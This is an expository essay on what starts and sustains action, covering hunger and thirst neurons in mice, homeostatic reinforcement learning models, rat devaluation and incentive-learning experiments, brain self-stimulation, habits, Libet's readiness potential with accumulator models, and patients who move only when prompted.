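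Thirst neurons stay active after a mouse sees water, until it drinks, and the mouse stops drinking as they fall quiet. AgRP neurons, by contrast, fall quiet at the start of a meal, yet the mouse goes on to eat. If AgRP neurons supply the drive to eat, it is hard to see what keeps the mouse eating.

*Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguishes a fast, temporary fall in response to the sight and smell of food from a slower, lasting fall that depends on calories. The quick fall therefore does not mean that the brain has treated the meal as already eaten. In a test described in Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger’s Alarm System*, seeing and smelling an unfamiliar, calorie-free strawberry gel did not quiet the neurons, and eating it quieted them only briefly. This suggests that mice learn which sights predict calories, though in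 Chen's experiments the neurons did respond to chocolate the first time a mouse encountered it.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, proposed that earlier activity in the AgRP neurons has a lasting effect on other parts of the brain. They used light to stimulate the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, and offered food only after switching the light off. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Delaying the food until half an hour after the stimulation ended reduced the effect only modestly.

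The same test on thirst neurons gave the opposite result. Mice licked about 500 times when water was available during light stimulation, but an hour of stimulation beforehand did not change how much they drank. The drive to drink depends on the current activity of the thirst neurons, whereas hunger neurons can still affect the drive to eat half an hour after they were active.

Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, found that this lasting effect requires neuropeptide Y, or NPY, which AgRP neurons release along with two other signalling chemicals. They gave mice constant access to food and turned the light on and off every two minutes. Normal mice ate as much with the light off as with it on. Mice that could not make NPY ate while the light was on and stopped within seconds of its going off. Blocking either of the other two chemicals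 did not have this effect. Restoring NPY in the AgRP neurons alone restored normal eating. Chen and colleagues estimated from the normal mice that the hunger signal builds up in about four minutes and takes about 47 minutes to decay.

These results are a problem for the idea that a present discrepancy sustains action. The mice in the stimulation experiments were well fed, and the light was off by the time they ate, so they had neither a shortage of energy nor ongoing stimulation of the neurons that normally respond to one. They kept eating because of the earlier stimulation, which had signaled a shortage that didn't exist. An ordinary meal can't show this, because the body is still short of energy, and that shortage could be what keeps the mouse eating even though its AgRP neurons have gone quiet.

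A defender of the idea can reply that the after-effect is a present state of the brain, so something present still sustains the eating. That seems right, but it weakens the original claim. The brain state is more like a record of a recent gap between the animal's condition and what it needs than a measure of the current gap. A thermostat built this way would keep the heater on for a while after the room had warmed up.

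The lasting effect of stimulating AgRP neurons supports searching for food as well as eating it. In the 2016 experiments, mice stimulated beforehand also worked hard at a lever for food after the light had gone off. This is evidence against the view that AgRP neurons drive only the search, so that the goal is met when the mouse sees food and something else takes over. The timing of the fall in AgRP activity does fit that view well.

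Hull's theory also fits hunger less well than thirst. Chen and colleagues found that mice would not press a lever to switch their AgRP neurons off, but would press to switch them on if they had learned to do so with food present. The researchers infer that activity in these neurons makes food more attractive for a while, and that the mouse eats because of this attraction rather than to escape hunger. Other studies have found that hunger is also unpleasant, and both accounts could be true.

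### Reward as a fall in distance

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives a mathematical version of Hull's theory. Reinforcement learning models usually take rewards as given, but Keramati and Gutkin derive them from the state of the body. Drive measures how far the body is from its set point, the ideal state, and the reward for an outcome is how much it lowers the drive.

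For a single quantity, such as the body's water, let the set point be *s* and the present level *h*. One version of their formula makes the drive the distance squared:

*D*(*h*) = (*s* − *h*)²

A drink that adds *k* units of water then earns the reward

*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*)

Suppose the set point is 10, the level is 4 and each drink adds 3 units:

| Drink | Level before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
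|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 7 | 36, 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7, 10 | 9, 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10, 13 | 0, 9 | −9 |

The same amount of water is worth three times as much to the thirstier mouse, and drinking past the set point becomes a punishment. A mouse that had learned these values would drink twice and then stop without a separate instruction. If drive equaled the distance from the set point, the rewards would be 3, 3 and −3, and the first drink would be worth no more than the second.

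The full model combines several needs by raising each distance to a power *n*, adding the results and taking the *m*th root of the total. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a mouse that lacks only water has the drives in the table. If it is also 6 units short of food, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, before the first drink and √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or about 37.1, afterwards. The drink's reward is therefore about 14 instead of 27. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why one strong need can make an animal less interested in satisfying another.

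They also prove that an animal that maximises its total reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, provided that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, overshooting doesn't reduce the total reward as long as the animal eventually returns to the set point. Suppose the mouse takes the third drink and later loses the extra 3 units, which brings it back to 10. Its rewards are 27, 9, −9 and 9, which add up to 36, the same total as stopping after two drinks. If each reward counts for only 0.9 times as much as one a step earlier, stopping after two drinks earns 35.1 and overshooting earns about 34.4.

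In the model, an animal can also learn to act before there is any discrepancy. Researchers gave animals a distinctive signal before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had been warming up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in a simulation and predict that animals could also learn to press a lever for warmth when a signal precedes cold.

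Since a drink takes a long time to reach the blood, the model assumes that the animal estimates its effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth. This explains an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. They soon switched to a new key when it delivered water to their mouths, but showed no interest in it when it delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. In the model, water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero, and so gives no reward. The result is awkward for Hull's original theory, because water in the stomach does reduce thirst. Hull might answer that the relief came too late for the animals to connect it with the key, whereas the mice that pressed for a break from the light got relief at once.

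The model is less successful at explaining why drinking stops. Keramati and Gutkin use the mouth's estimate to calculate reward but hold that satiation depends only on the water that enters the body. In their equations this water changes the animal's level immediately, but a real mouse takes time to absorb it. If the mouse's level stayed at 4 until then, the estimated reward of every drink would be 27. After five drinks the mouse would have 15 units still to absorb, enough to raise its level to 19 and its drive to 81, more than twice the starting value. The sham-drinking experiments conflict more directly with the assumption about satiation, since the animals' thirst fell although they absorbed no water.

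The fix is to calculate reward from the forecast level rather than the present one. After the first drink the mouse would act as if its level were 7, and after the second as if it were 10, so it would stop in time. The thirst neurons seem to do something like this, since their activity reflects both the blood's present state and the water that has yet to reach it.

Animals also work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the taste makes them overestimate how far saccharin will reduce their need. But the sham-drinking experiments show that animals can unlearn such an estimate. If their liking for saccharin does not fade, either evolution has fixed the estimate, which Keramati and Gutkin allow, or the animals want the sweetness for some reason other than need.

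## A rat pressing a lever for food

When a thirsty mouse drinks, its body needs water, it wants water, and it acts to get water. Psychologists have separated the need, the want and the action by training rats to press a lever for food and then changing either the food or the rat. Their experiments bear on whether an unmet need is enough to start an action, and whether an action can start without one.

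### The devaluation test

A hungry rat might press a lever because it wants food and expects to get it. Or, as Hull thought, relief from hunger after earlier presses might have strengthened its tendency to press whenever it sees the lever, so it need not expect food. An observer would see the same behaviour either way.

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that separates the two explanations. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe what is now called the devaluation test:

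1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rats ate some pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds of this they ate fewer pellets. Control rats had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the controls. Illness had never followed a press, so it could not have punished pressing directly. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing brought something they disliked. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. If relief from hunger had only strengthened a tendency to press, the rats would have pressed as much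 as before.

Robert Rescorla's experiments count against another explanation, that the chamber reminded the rats of the pellets and put them off doing anything there. He trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made one of the foods sickening. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food. Dickinson and colleagues later used a single pole, which rats pushed left for one food and right for another. The rats pushed less in the direction that had earned the food they no longer wanted, though both actions involved the same object.

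A rat that passes this test has a goal in a stronger sense than a thermostat does. The rat acts on what it has learned about the result of its action, and it acts less when it wants that result less.

### Hunger alone does not raise the value of a food

If a rat presses a lever for food because it wants the food, it should press more when it is hungrier. In 1992 Bernard Balleine tested this with foods that were new to his rats. *Animal emotion* describes how he trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested all of them without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats that had previously eaten the food while hungry did press more when hungry again.

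Hunger alone therefore did not raise the food's incentive value, which is how strongly an outcome attracts an animal. The rats first had to learn what the food was like when they were hungry, a process psychologists call incentive learning. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports a similar effect in mice.

The same thing happens when a need goes away. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) let 32 rats try a flavoured drink, half of them while thirsty and half after they had drunk all the water they wanted. While thirsty, all the rats then learned to press a lever for that drink. Before the test, half of each group had free access to water. The table shows lever presses in the test, when no drink was delivered, as a percentage of presses in the last training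 session.

| When the rats had first tried the drink | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

The rats in the top right cell no longer needed the drink, but they worked for it at least as hard as thirsty rats did. They seem to have worked harder, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Only the rats that had already tasted the drink when they weren't thirsty pressed less.

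When an animal's need changes, the new need can also fail to increase the action that would meet it. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that learned, while hungry, to earn pellets with one action and a sugar solution with another. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats did not favour the action that had earned the sugar solution unless they had already drunk the solution while thirsty.

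These results are surprising partly because animals rarely have to satisfy a familiar need with an unfamiliar food. A need affects what an animal wants only through what the animal has learned. An adult rat has eaten its usual food while hungry hundreds of times, so hunger can immediately raise the food's value. The mice in Allen's experiments, which pressed for water when light activated their thirst neurons, had also drunk water while thirsty before.

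Even sickness may not stop a rat from working for a food until the rat has tasted it again. In the 1981 experiment, the rats had several chances to taste the pellets after first becoming ill. Balleine and Dickinson later paired sugar solution with illness only once, and the rats kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. The online essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* retells a similar experience Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

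### A lever that signals salt

Another experiment seems to contradict these findings. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with levers that served only as signals. One lever slid out of the wall just before a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth, which the rats found disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

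After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that together produce the bodily state of severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day the rats saw the levers again, with no salt delivered. When the salt lever first appeared, they went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pushed it down over ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change. When the rats had recovered their salt balance some days later, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

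Such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to these rats, so they had no pleasant memory of it to act on. Unlike Balleine's rats, they responded to a new need without first learning how the thing they needed tasted in that state.

Robinson and Berridge describe the attraction as "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a desire based on judging that something would be good. In a simplified version of their formula, which leaves out later rewards, the pull of a cue is

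*V* = *r* + log *κ*

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned and *κ* represents the present state of its body and brain. Suppose *r* is −2 for the salt lever. When the rat is in the same state as during training, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull stays at −2 and the lever repels the rat. If salt shortage raises *κ* to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3 and the pull becomes −2 + 3 = +1.

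The formula needs a separate *κ* for each kind of reward, because increasing a single shared *κ* would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. *Reward Bases* (2024) presents a model with this separation. The animal learns separately how much salt and how much sugar each cue predicts, and its current needs determine how much each prediction counts. A shortage of salt can then immediately change the appeal of the salt lever without affecting the sugar lever.

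The need for salt was not enough by itself here either. The rats also had to know that this lever went with salt, and the lever that predicted nothing remained unattractive. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that brain activity followed the same pattern. In a midbrain area that supplies dopamine, a chemical important in motivation, a marker of nerve-cell activity increased significantly when salt shortage was combined with the lever, but not with salt shortage alone.

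### Why the cue changed at once

One way to reconcile the experiments is to distinguish a learned action from a response to a cue. Balleine's rats pressed a lever because pressing had produced food. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a lever whose appearance had been followed by salt regardless of what they did. The metal was not salty, and pushing it had never produced salt, so approaching it did not help them get any.

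Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain works out the two kinds of value differently. When a cue calls to mind a salty taste, the brain can evaluate that taste according to the body's present state. It may instead choose an action by remembering how good the outcome was. A rat that remembers a food only from times when it was full has no memory of how good the food is when it is hungry.

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach food. A change in hunger immediately affected how often they opened the flap, but not how often they pressed the lever. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

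Balleine and colleagues examined this more directly by training thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Immediately after tasting the sugar, some rats received an injection that made them ill. Others received it six hours later, too late to affect their liking for the sugar. The next day, with no sugar delivered, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first just as much. In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action too.

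Balleine and colleagues conclude that the food's remembered value controls the earlier action, while cues from the food influence the later one. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* offers another explanation, that bodily reactions such as nausea or salivation occur only in response to what seems about to happen. If so, a few seconds' delay or a few extra steps might be enough to make an animal depend on memory. The salt came as soon as the lever retracted, whereas a rat that presses for food still has to walk over to get it. The two explanations are hard to separate because moving an action closer to the food usually brings it closer to the food's cues too.

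The distinction between cues and actions is also less clear than it sounds. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier reports that salt-deprived rats pressed more on a lever that had been paired with salt. They answer that such a lever is both something to press and a cue for salt. They may be right, but then the sight of a lever can affect pressing even when pressing has also been a means to an end.

### Working for things the body does not need

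A need might be required to start an action even if it is not enough by itself. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby challenged Hull's account of reward by showing that hungry rats learned to work for saccharin, though it left them as hungry as before.

Sheffield and Roby's result shows that an outcome can be rewarding without reducing a need. It does not show that an animal can act without a need, because their rats were hungry. A drive theorist could answer, much as Keramati and Gutkin do, that the rats overestimated how much saccharin would reduce their need because of its taste. But Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, note evidence that rats do not learn this mistake from other sweet foods. Their preference for saccharin persists through repeated tests, and very young rats prefer it to lactose, the sugar in their mothers' milk.

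Valenstein and Weber raise a different objection, that saccharin may pass through the body unchanged and still affect it. They injected rats with enough insulin to kill about half of untreated animals. Rats that drank saccharin died more often than rats that drank water, so saccharin does something in the body besides stimulate the tongue. This gives Hull's theory little support, however. One possibility they suggest is that saccharin increases the amount of insulin available, which would be expected to lower blood sugar and so make a hungry rat's shortage worse.

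Sweetness without nutrition seems to be a weaker reward, though the evidence is mixed. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it but, unlike sucrose, did not lead them to work harder over time. In *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* (2026), mice clearly preferred sucrose to saccharin. But *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* describes food-restricted rats that gradually came to prefer saccharin to glucose, even as the experimenters doubled the strength of the glucose.

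Nutrients can also reward an animal that has no shortage of food. *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes an experiment that Anthony Sclafani and Jeffrey Nissenbaum published in 1988. Their rats always had as much complete food as they wanted. Whenever the rats drank one flavoured solution, a tube delivered a carbohydrate solution to their stomachs. They came to choose that flavour 96 per cent of the time.

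In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found a more dramatic case of reward without need. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds was giving a rat brief electrical pulses through a wire in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. He and Milner then let rats deliver the pulses to themselves by pressing a lever.

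In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports that rats given no stimulation pressed a pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When pressing the pedal stimulated certain parts of the brain through a wire, they pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. In another test, rats had to cross a floor that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats crossing for food after a day without eating.

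The current often seems to turn drives on, though a drive theorist could suppose that it quiets some drive. Olds found that stimulation at one rewarding site increased eating by almost 50 per cent. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes later experiments in which rewarding electrodes made rats suddenly start eating, drinking or mating. Under Hull's theory, a drive is unpleasant, so animals should not work to increase it. Olds allowed that the current might reduce some competing drive, or reach separate, adjacent areas for drive and reward. Both explanations are possible, but they make the theory much harder to test.

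Another reply is that each pulse creates a craving that the next one relieves. This could explain why a rat continues, but not why it starts again the next day. Olds trained hungry rats to run through a maze to a pedal that stimulated their brains. Their first run each day came before any stimulation that day, yet its average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth.

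Each of Olds's experiments leaves at least one objection open. The maze rats had received no recent pulse but were hungry, while the rats that crossed the electrified floor were well fed but had just received three pulses. A drive theorist would have to explain the two results differently. The theorist could instead call wanting the current a drive, but that would make the theory true by definition, like Mises's claim about uneasiness.

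All this fits the definition of agency more easily than it fits Hull's theory, because the definition requires an unmet goal, not an unmet bodily need. A well-fed rat may have the goal of tasting something sweet or receiving another pulse. The definition's claim that action ends when the goal is met is harder to defend. Rats with wires in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted, even though each press delivered the pulse they had pressed for. Rats with wires further forward in the brain did slow down. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

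### Pressing that outlives its goal

The devaluation test can also give the opposite result. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after learning to associate the pellets with illness, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as controls. Psychologists call this a habit. As Hull's theory would predict, the lever triggers the response whether or not the rat still wants the food.

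The rule for delivering food also matters. If every press has the same chance of earning food, a rat that presses faster earns more. If food becomes available only after varying intervals, pressing faster makes little difference. Rats trained under the second rule tend to be less sensitive to devaluation, perhaps because they have less experience of changing what they get by pressing.

A rat might seem to press out of habit only because the illness failed to make it dislike the food, or made it dislike the food only in the place where it was ill. Researchers check for this in several ways. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), most of the sessions that paired food with illness took place in the chambers where the rats had learned to press. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats that had become ill after eating sucrose pellets pressed as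 much as controls while no pellets came, but less than controls once pressing delivered pellets again. They had disliked the pellets all along, but the dislike did not affect their pressing until the pellets appeared.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that had received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. After illness had put them off the food, they pressed the lever as much as controls but visited the food tray less during the same test. Some of the rats had also received eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and the others had received a harmless salt solution instead. When pressing produced the food again, the rats in the salt-solution group that disliked it pressed less, while those in the eticlopride group that disliked it kept pressing at the same rate as controls.

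Lever pressing that looks like a habit after long training can still change with experience. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), rats were trained while hungry and later fed until full. After moderate training, a brief taste of the pellets while full made the rats press less. After long training, a brief taste no longer had this effect, but a longer period of eating the pellets while full did. The study attributes the weaker effect of the brief taste to the many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than to the extra pressing. The apparent habit may partly have reflected a high value the rats placed on the food, which a brief taste was not enough to lower.

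A habitual press is a problem for the idea that an agent moves because its goal is unmet. The rat no longer wants the pellet, so the missing pellet cannot be what moves it. Its goal might now be just to push the lever down, since the press still adjusts to where the lever is and ends when the lever has moved. On Frankfurt's account, this would make the press an action if the rat itself guides it. But this goal does not explain why the rat takes it up again once the lever is back in its starting position. The rat's training explains that. In Dretske's terms, the pellets it once wanted are part of the structuring cause of the press, while the sight of the lever triggers it.

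People have habits, but psychologists have had trouble producing them in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for sweets or corn chips, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to a reward losing its value. In 2022 four laboratories published a joint study, planned in advance, that also found no overall effect of the amount of training. Their further analyses suggested that the effect of training might depend on how stressed people felt, but they had not set out to test this.

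These failures could mean that human habits take far more than a few days of button-pressing to form, or that people in an experiment think about what they are doing and suppress the habit. A 2019 study by Robert Hardwick and colleagues supports the second possibility. Volunteers practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols over four days, then learned new keys for some of the symbols. They pressed the new keys when they had plenty of time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. The volunteers' instructions had changed, whereas the rat had lost its appetite for the reward, so the two situations are not quite the same. But the result suggests that a habit can be ready to start a movement before the person's present goal has had time to stop it.

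## Unprompted movement in volunteers and patients

In a lever-pressing experiment, the sight of the lever can prompt a rat to press it. Experimenters can also ask people to move whenever they choose, with no signal to respond to. Recording the brain during such a task might show what starts the movement.

### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment of this kind came from a team led by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports results from five college students. Each student reclined in a lounge chair and watched a spot of light circle a screen like the second hand of a clock, once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full circle, the student could flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any time. In most sessions the researchers also told the students to let the urge to move appear on its own, without planning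 it. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

Researchers used scalp electrodes to record the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that can begin a second or more before people move at their own pace. They could not measure it reliably in a single trial, so they averaged 40 recordings aligned to the moment the forearm muscle became active.

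| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when the student reported planning some of the 40 movements | 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, when the student reported planning none of them | 535 milliseconds |
| Student is aware of wanting to move | 204 milliseconds |
| Student is aware of moving | 86 milliseconds |

The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before students were aware of wanting to move, even when they had planned nothing. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act.

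The reported times are not exact. On average, students thought they had moved before their muscles were active. When the researchers gave them a faint pulse on the hand instead, they reported it about 50 milliseconds too early. But correcting for that error puts the urge about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap. A few movements came with no reported urge. Three of the five students said some of their movements had surprised them.

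The students moved only to follow the instructions, so their goal was to flex a wrist at some point in the trial. Until a student does so, the goal is as unmet after four seconds as after nine. It can therefore explain why the student moves, but not when. Broad raised the same difficulty for agent causation. In Dretske's terms, the instructions are part of the structuring cause, and Libet was looking for the triggering cause.

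### A signal that drifts to a threshold

Libet's conclusion assumes that the decision to move has begun when the readiness potential begins. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, propose that the decision comes much later and that most of the build-up is random fluctuation. In their model, a level of activity *x* changes in small steps until it reaches a threshold, and the movement follows. Each step is

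Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

The terms have these meanings, with the values that Schurger and colleagues used:

- Δ*t* is the length of a step, one thousandth of a second.
- *I* is urgency, a constant upward push of 0.11 per second. It represents the volunteers' general understanding that they should move before too long.
- *k* is the leak, set at 0.5. The higher *x* is, the faster it drains away.
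- *ξ* is noise, a new random number at each step, as likely to be negative as positive. The constant *c*, set at 0.1, determines how much the noise matters.

The threshold is 0.298. Without noise, *x* would rise to 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22, where the leak cancels the urgency, and stay there, so the volunteer would never move. With noise, *x* fluctuates around 0.22, typically by about 0.1 in either direction, so it usually crosses the threshold before long. Above 0.22 the leak is stronger than the urgency, so only noise can raise *x* to the threshold. At 0.28, for example, urgency adds 0.11 per second and the leak removes 0.14.

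The average then rises slowly before the movement even if nothing was preparing it. A simpler process with no urgency or leak shows why. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails, and triggers a movement when it first reaches 3. Nine sequences of seven tosses first reach 3 on the seventh toss. Averaged over those nine, the counter is at 0 before the first toss and at 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 2 and 3 after each successive toss.

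Every toss was fair, but the average climbs slowly and then steeply because we kept only the sequences that ended at 3. Averaged over all 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, the counter would stay at 0 throughout. Researchers who study the readiness potential similarly keep only the stretches of recording that end in a movement and line them up at that moment, so their average leaves out similar fluctuations that did not reach the threshold.

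Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 volunteers. They chose the values of the model's urgency, leak and threshold that best matched how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential until 150 milliseconds before the movement. The researchers attribute later activity to carrying out the movement.

They then tested the prediction that a constantly fluctuating signal will sometimes be near the threshold when an unexpected cue arrives, and that the response will then be quick. In a second task, volunteers again moved whenever they liked, but a click could come at any time, and they then had to press a button as fast as possible. The voltage before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The volunteers could not have been preparing for a click they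 did not expect. The fast responses also did not come later in the trial, as they would if readiness had built up while people waited.

On this account, the decision to move comes when the signal crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. The volunteers reported feeling the urge to move at almost exactly that time. The gap Libet found would then be the time between the decision and a fluctuation that happened to precede it, which could equally have died away. Schurger and colleagues add that their results show only that the readiness potential could arise this way, not that it does.

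In the model, the unmet goal makes a movement likely within the next several seconds, and noise largely determines the exact moment. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that the constant input and the fluctuations both contribute to the decision in models of this type. The constant input, *I*, represents the goal. If *I* were zero, *x* would hover around zero and would have to stray about three times its typical distance to reach the threshold, so movements would be much rarer. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper who puts a cup of coffee within reach, meaning to drink it. Sooner or later she will take a sip, but there may be no reason why she reaches for the cup now and not half a second later.

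### Choices that matter

A wrist movement at an arbitrary moment is a poor example of most human action. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. On each trial, a volunteer saw the names of two charities and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In some blocks of trials, the choice determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 either way.

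The volunteers chose more carefully when $1,000 was at stake. They took over two seconds to choose, and their choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 99 per cent of the time if the ratings were far apart and 83 per cent if they were close. When the key made no difference, they took about one second and agreed with their ratings about half the time, as expected by chance.

The usual readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before choices that mattered. In the last second before the key press, 14 of the 18 volunteers showed a reliable downward trend in voltage for arbitrary choices, but only 5 did for choices that mattered. A later signal, which reflects preparation of one hand rather than the other, was the same in both conditions. If the readiness potential were simply the brain preparing to move, it should have appeared in both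 conditions, since the volunteers saw the same kind of display and made the same movements.

Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model to explain this. In their version, one process accumulates noise in a brain region beneath the electrode, and another, elsewhere in the brain, accumulates the value of each option. The hand whose signal reaches the threshold first is chosen, but the noise process determines only arbitrary choices. When the values determine the choice, the noise process stops at whatever level it has reached, so averaging backward from the movement shows only a slight slope.

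The experiment does not show that people make important choices consciously. The researchers did not ask when the volunteers felt they had decided, and expect other brain activity to come before such choices. Their task also differs from Libet's because even the arbitrary key presses had a prompt. The charities' names appeared on a screen, and the volunteers had to answer as soon as they had decided. The clearest lesson is that Libet's result may not apply to actions people have reasons for.

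Researchers still disagree about how much of the build-up is noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had volunteers wait for a target to appear and let them skip the wait whenever they chose. In other blocks, they told the volunteers when to skip. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so when people chose the moment themselves, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce the result only if the noise decreased before a self-initiated action, a decrease the original model does not explain.

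Evidence from mice also suggests that self-initiated movement involves more than noise. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, mice pulled a lever for water without any cue. Activity across the surface of the brain predicted a pull better than chance three to five seconds beforehand. An accumulator would also allow some prediction, since a signal already close to its threshold is more likely to cross it soon. But with the leak that Schurger and colleagues fitted to people, a chance rise in the signal shrinks to about a fifth of its size in three seconds and to less than a tenth in five. A rise could last longer if the noise at each moment depended on earlier noise. Schurger (2018) extended the model to this kind of noise in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, because real brain activity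 has it. The mice also wanted water, whereas Libet's students had nothing to gain from moving.

Researchers have more recently tried to show where the slow build-up comes from. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* reports that Jake Gavenas, working with Maoz and Schurger, simulated spontaneous activity in simple networks of neurons to study how action could arise without outside input. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that the brain uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a common view now is that radical readings of Libet's results, on which intentions do not cause actions, rest on faulty concepts and evidence.

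### People who act only when asked

Some people with brain damage can move, speak and reason but do almost nothing unless somebody prompts them. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation, among other names. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to start and select movements. People with a related condition, akinetic mutism, are awake and not paralysed but hardly move or speak. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* describes a patient who developed akinetic mutism, without the usual movement problems, after strokes on both sides of the brain in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia.

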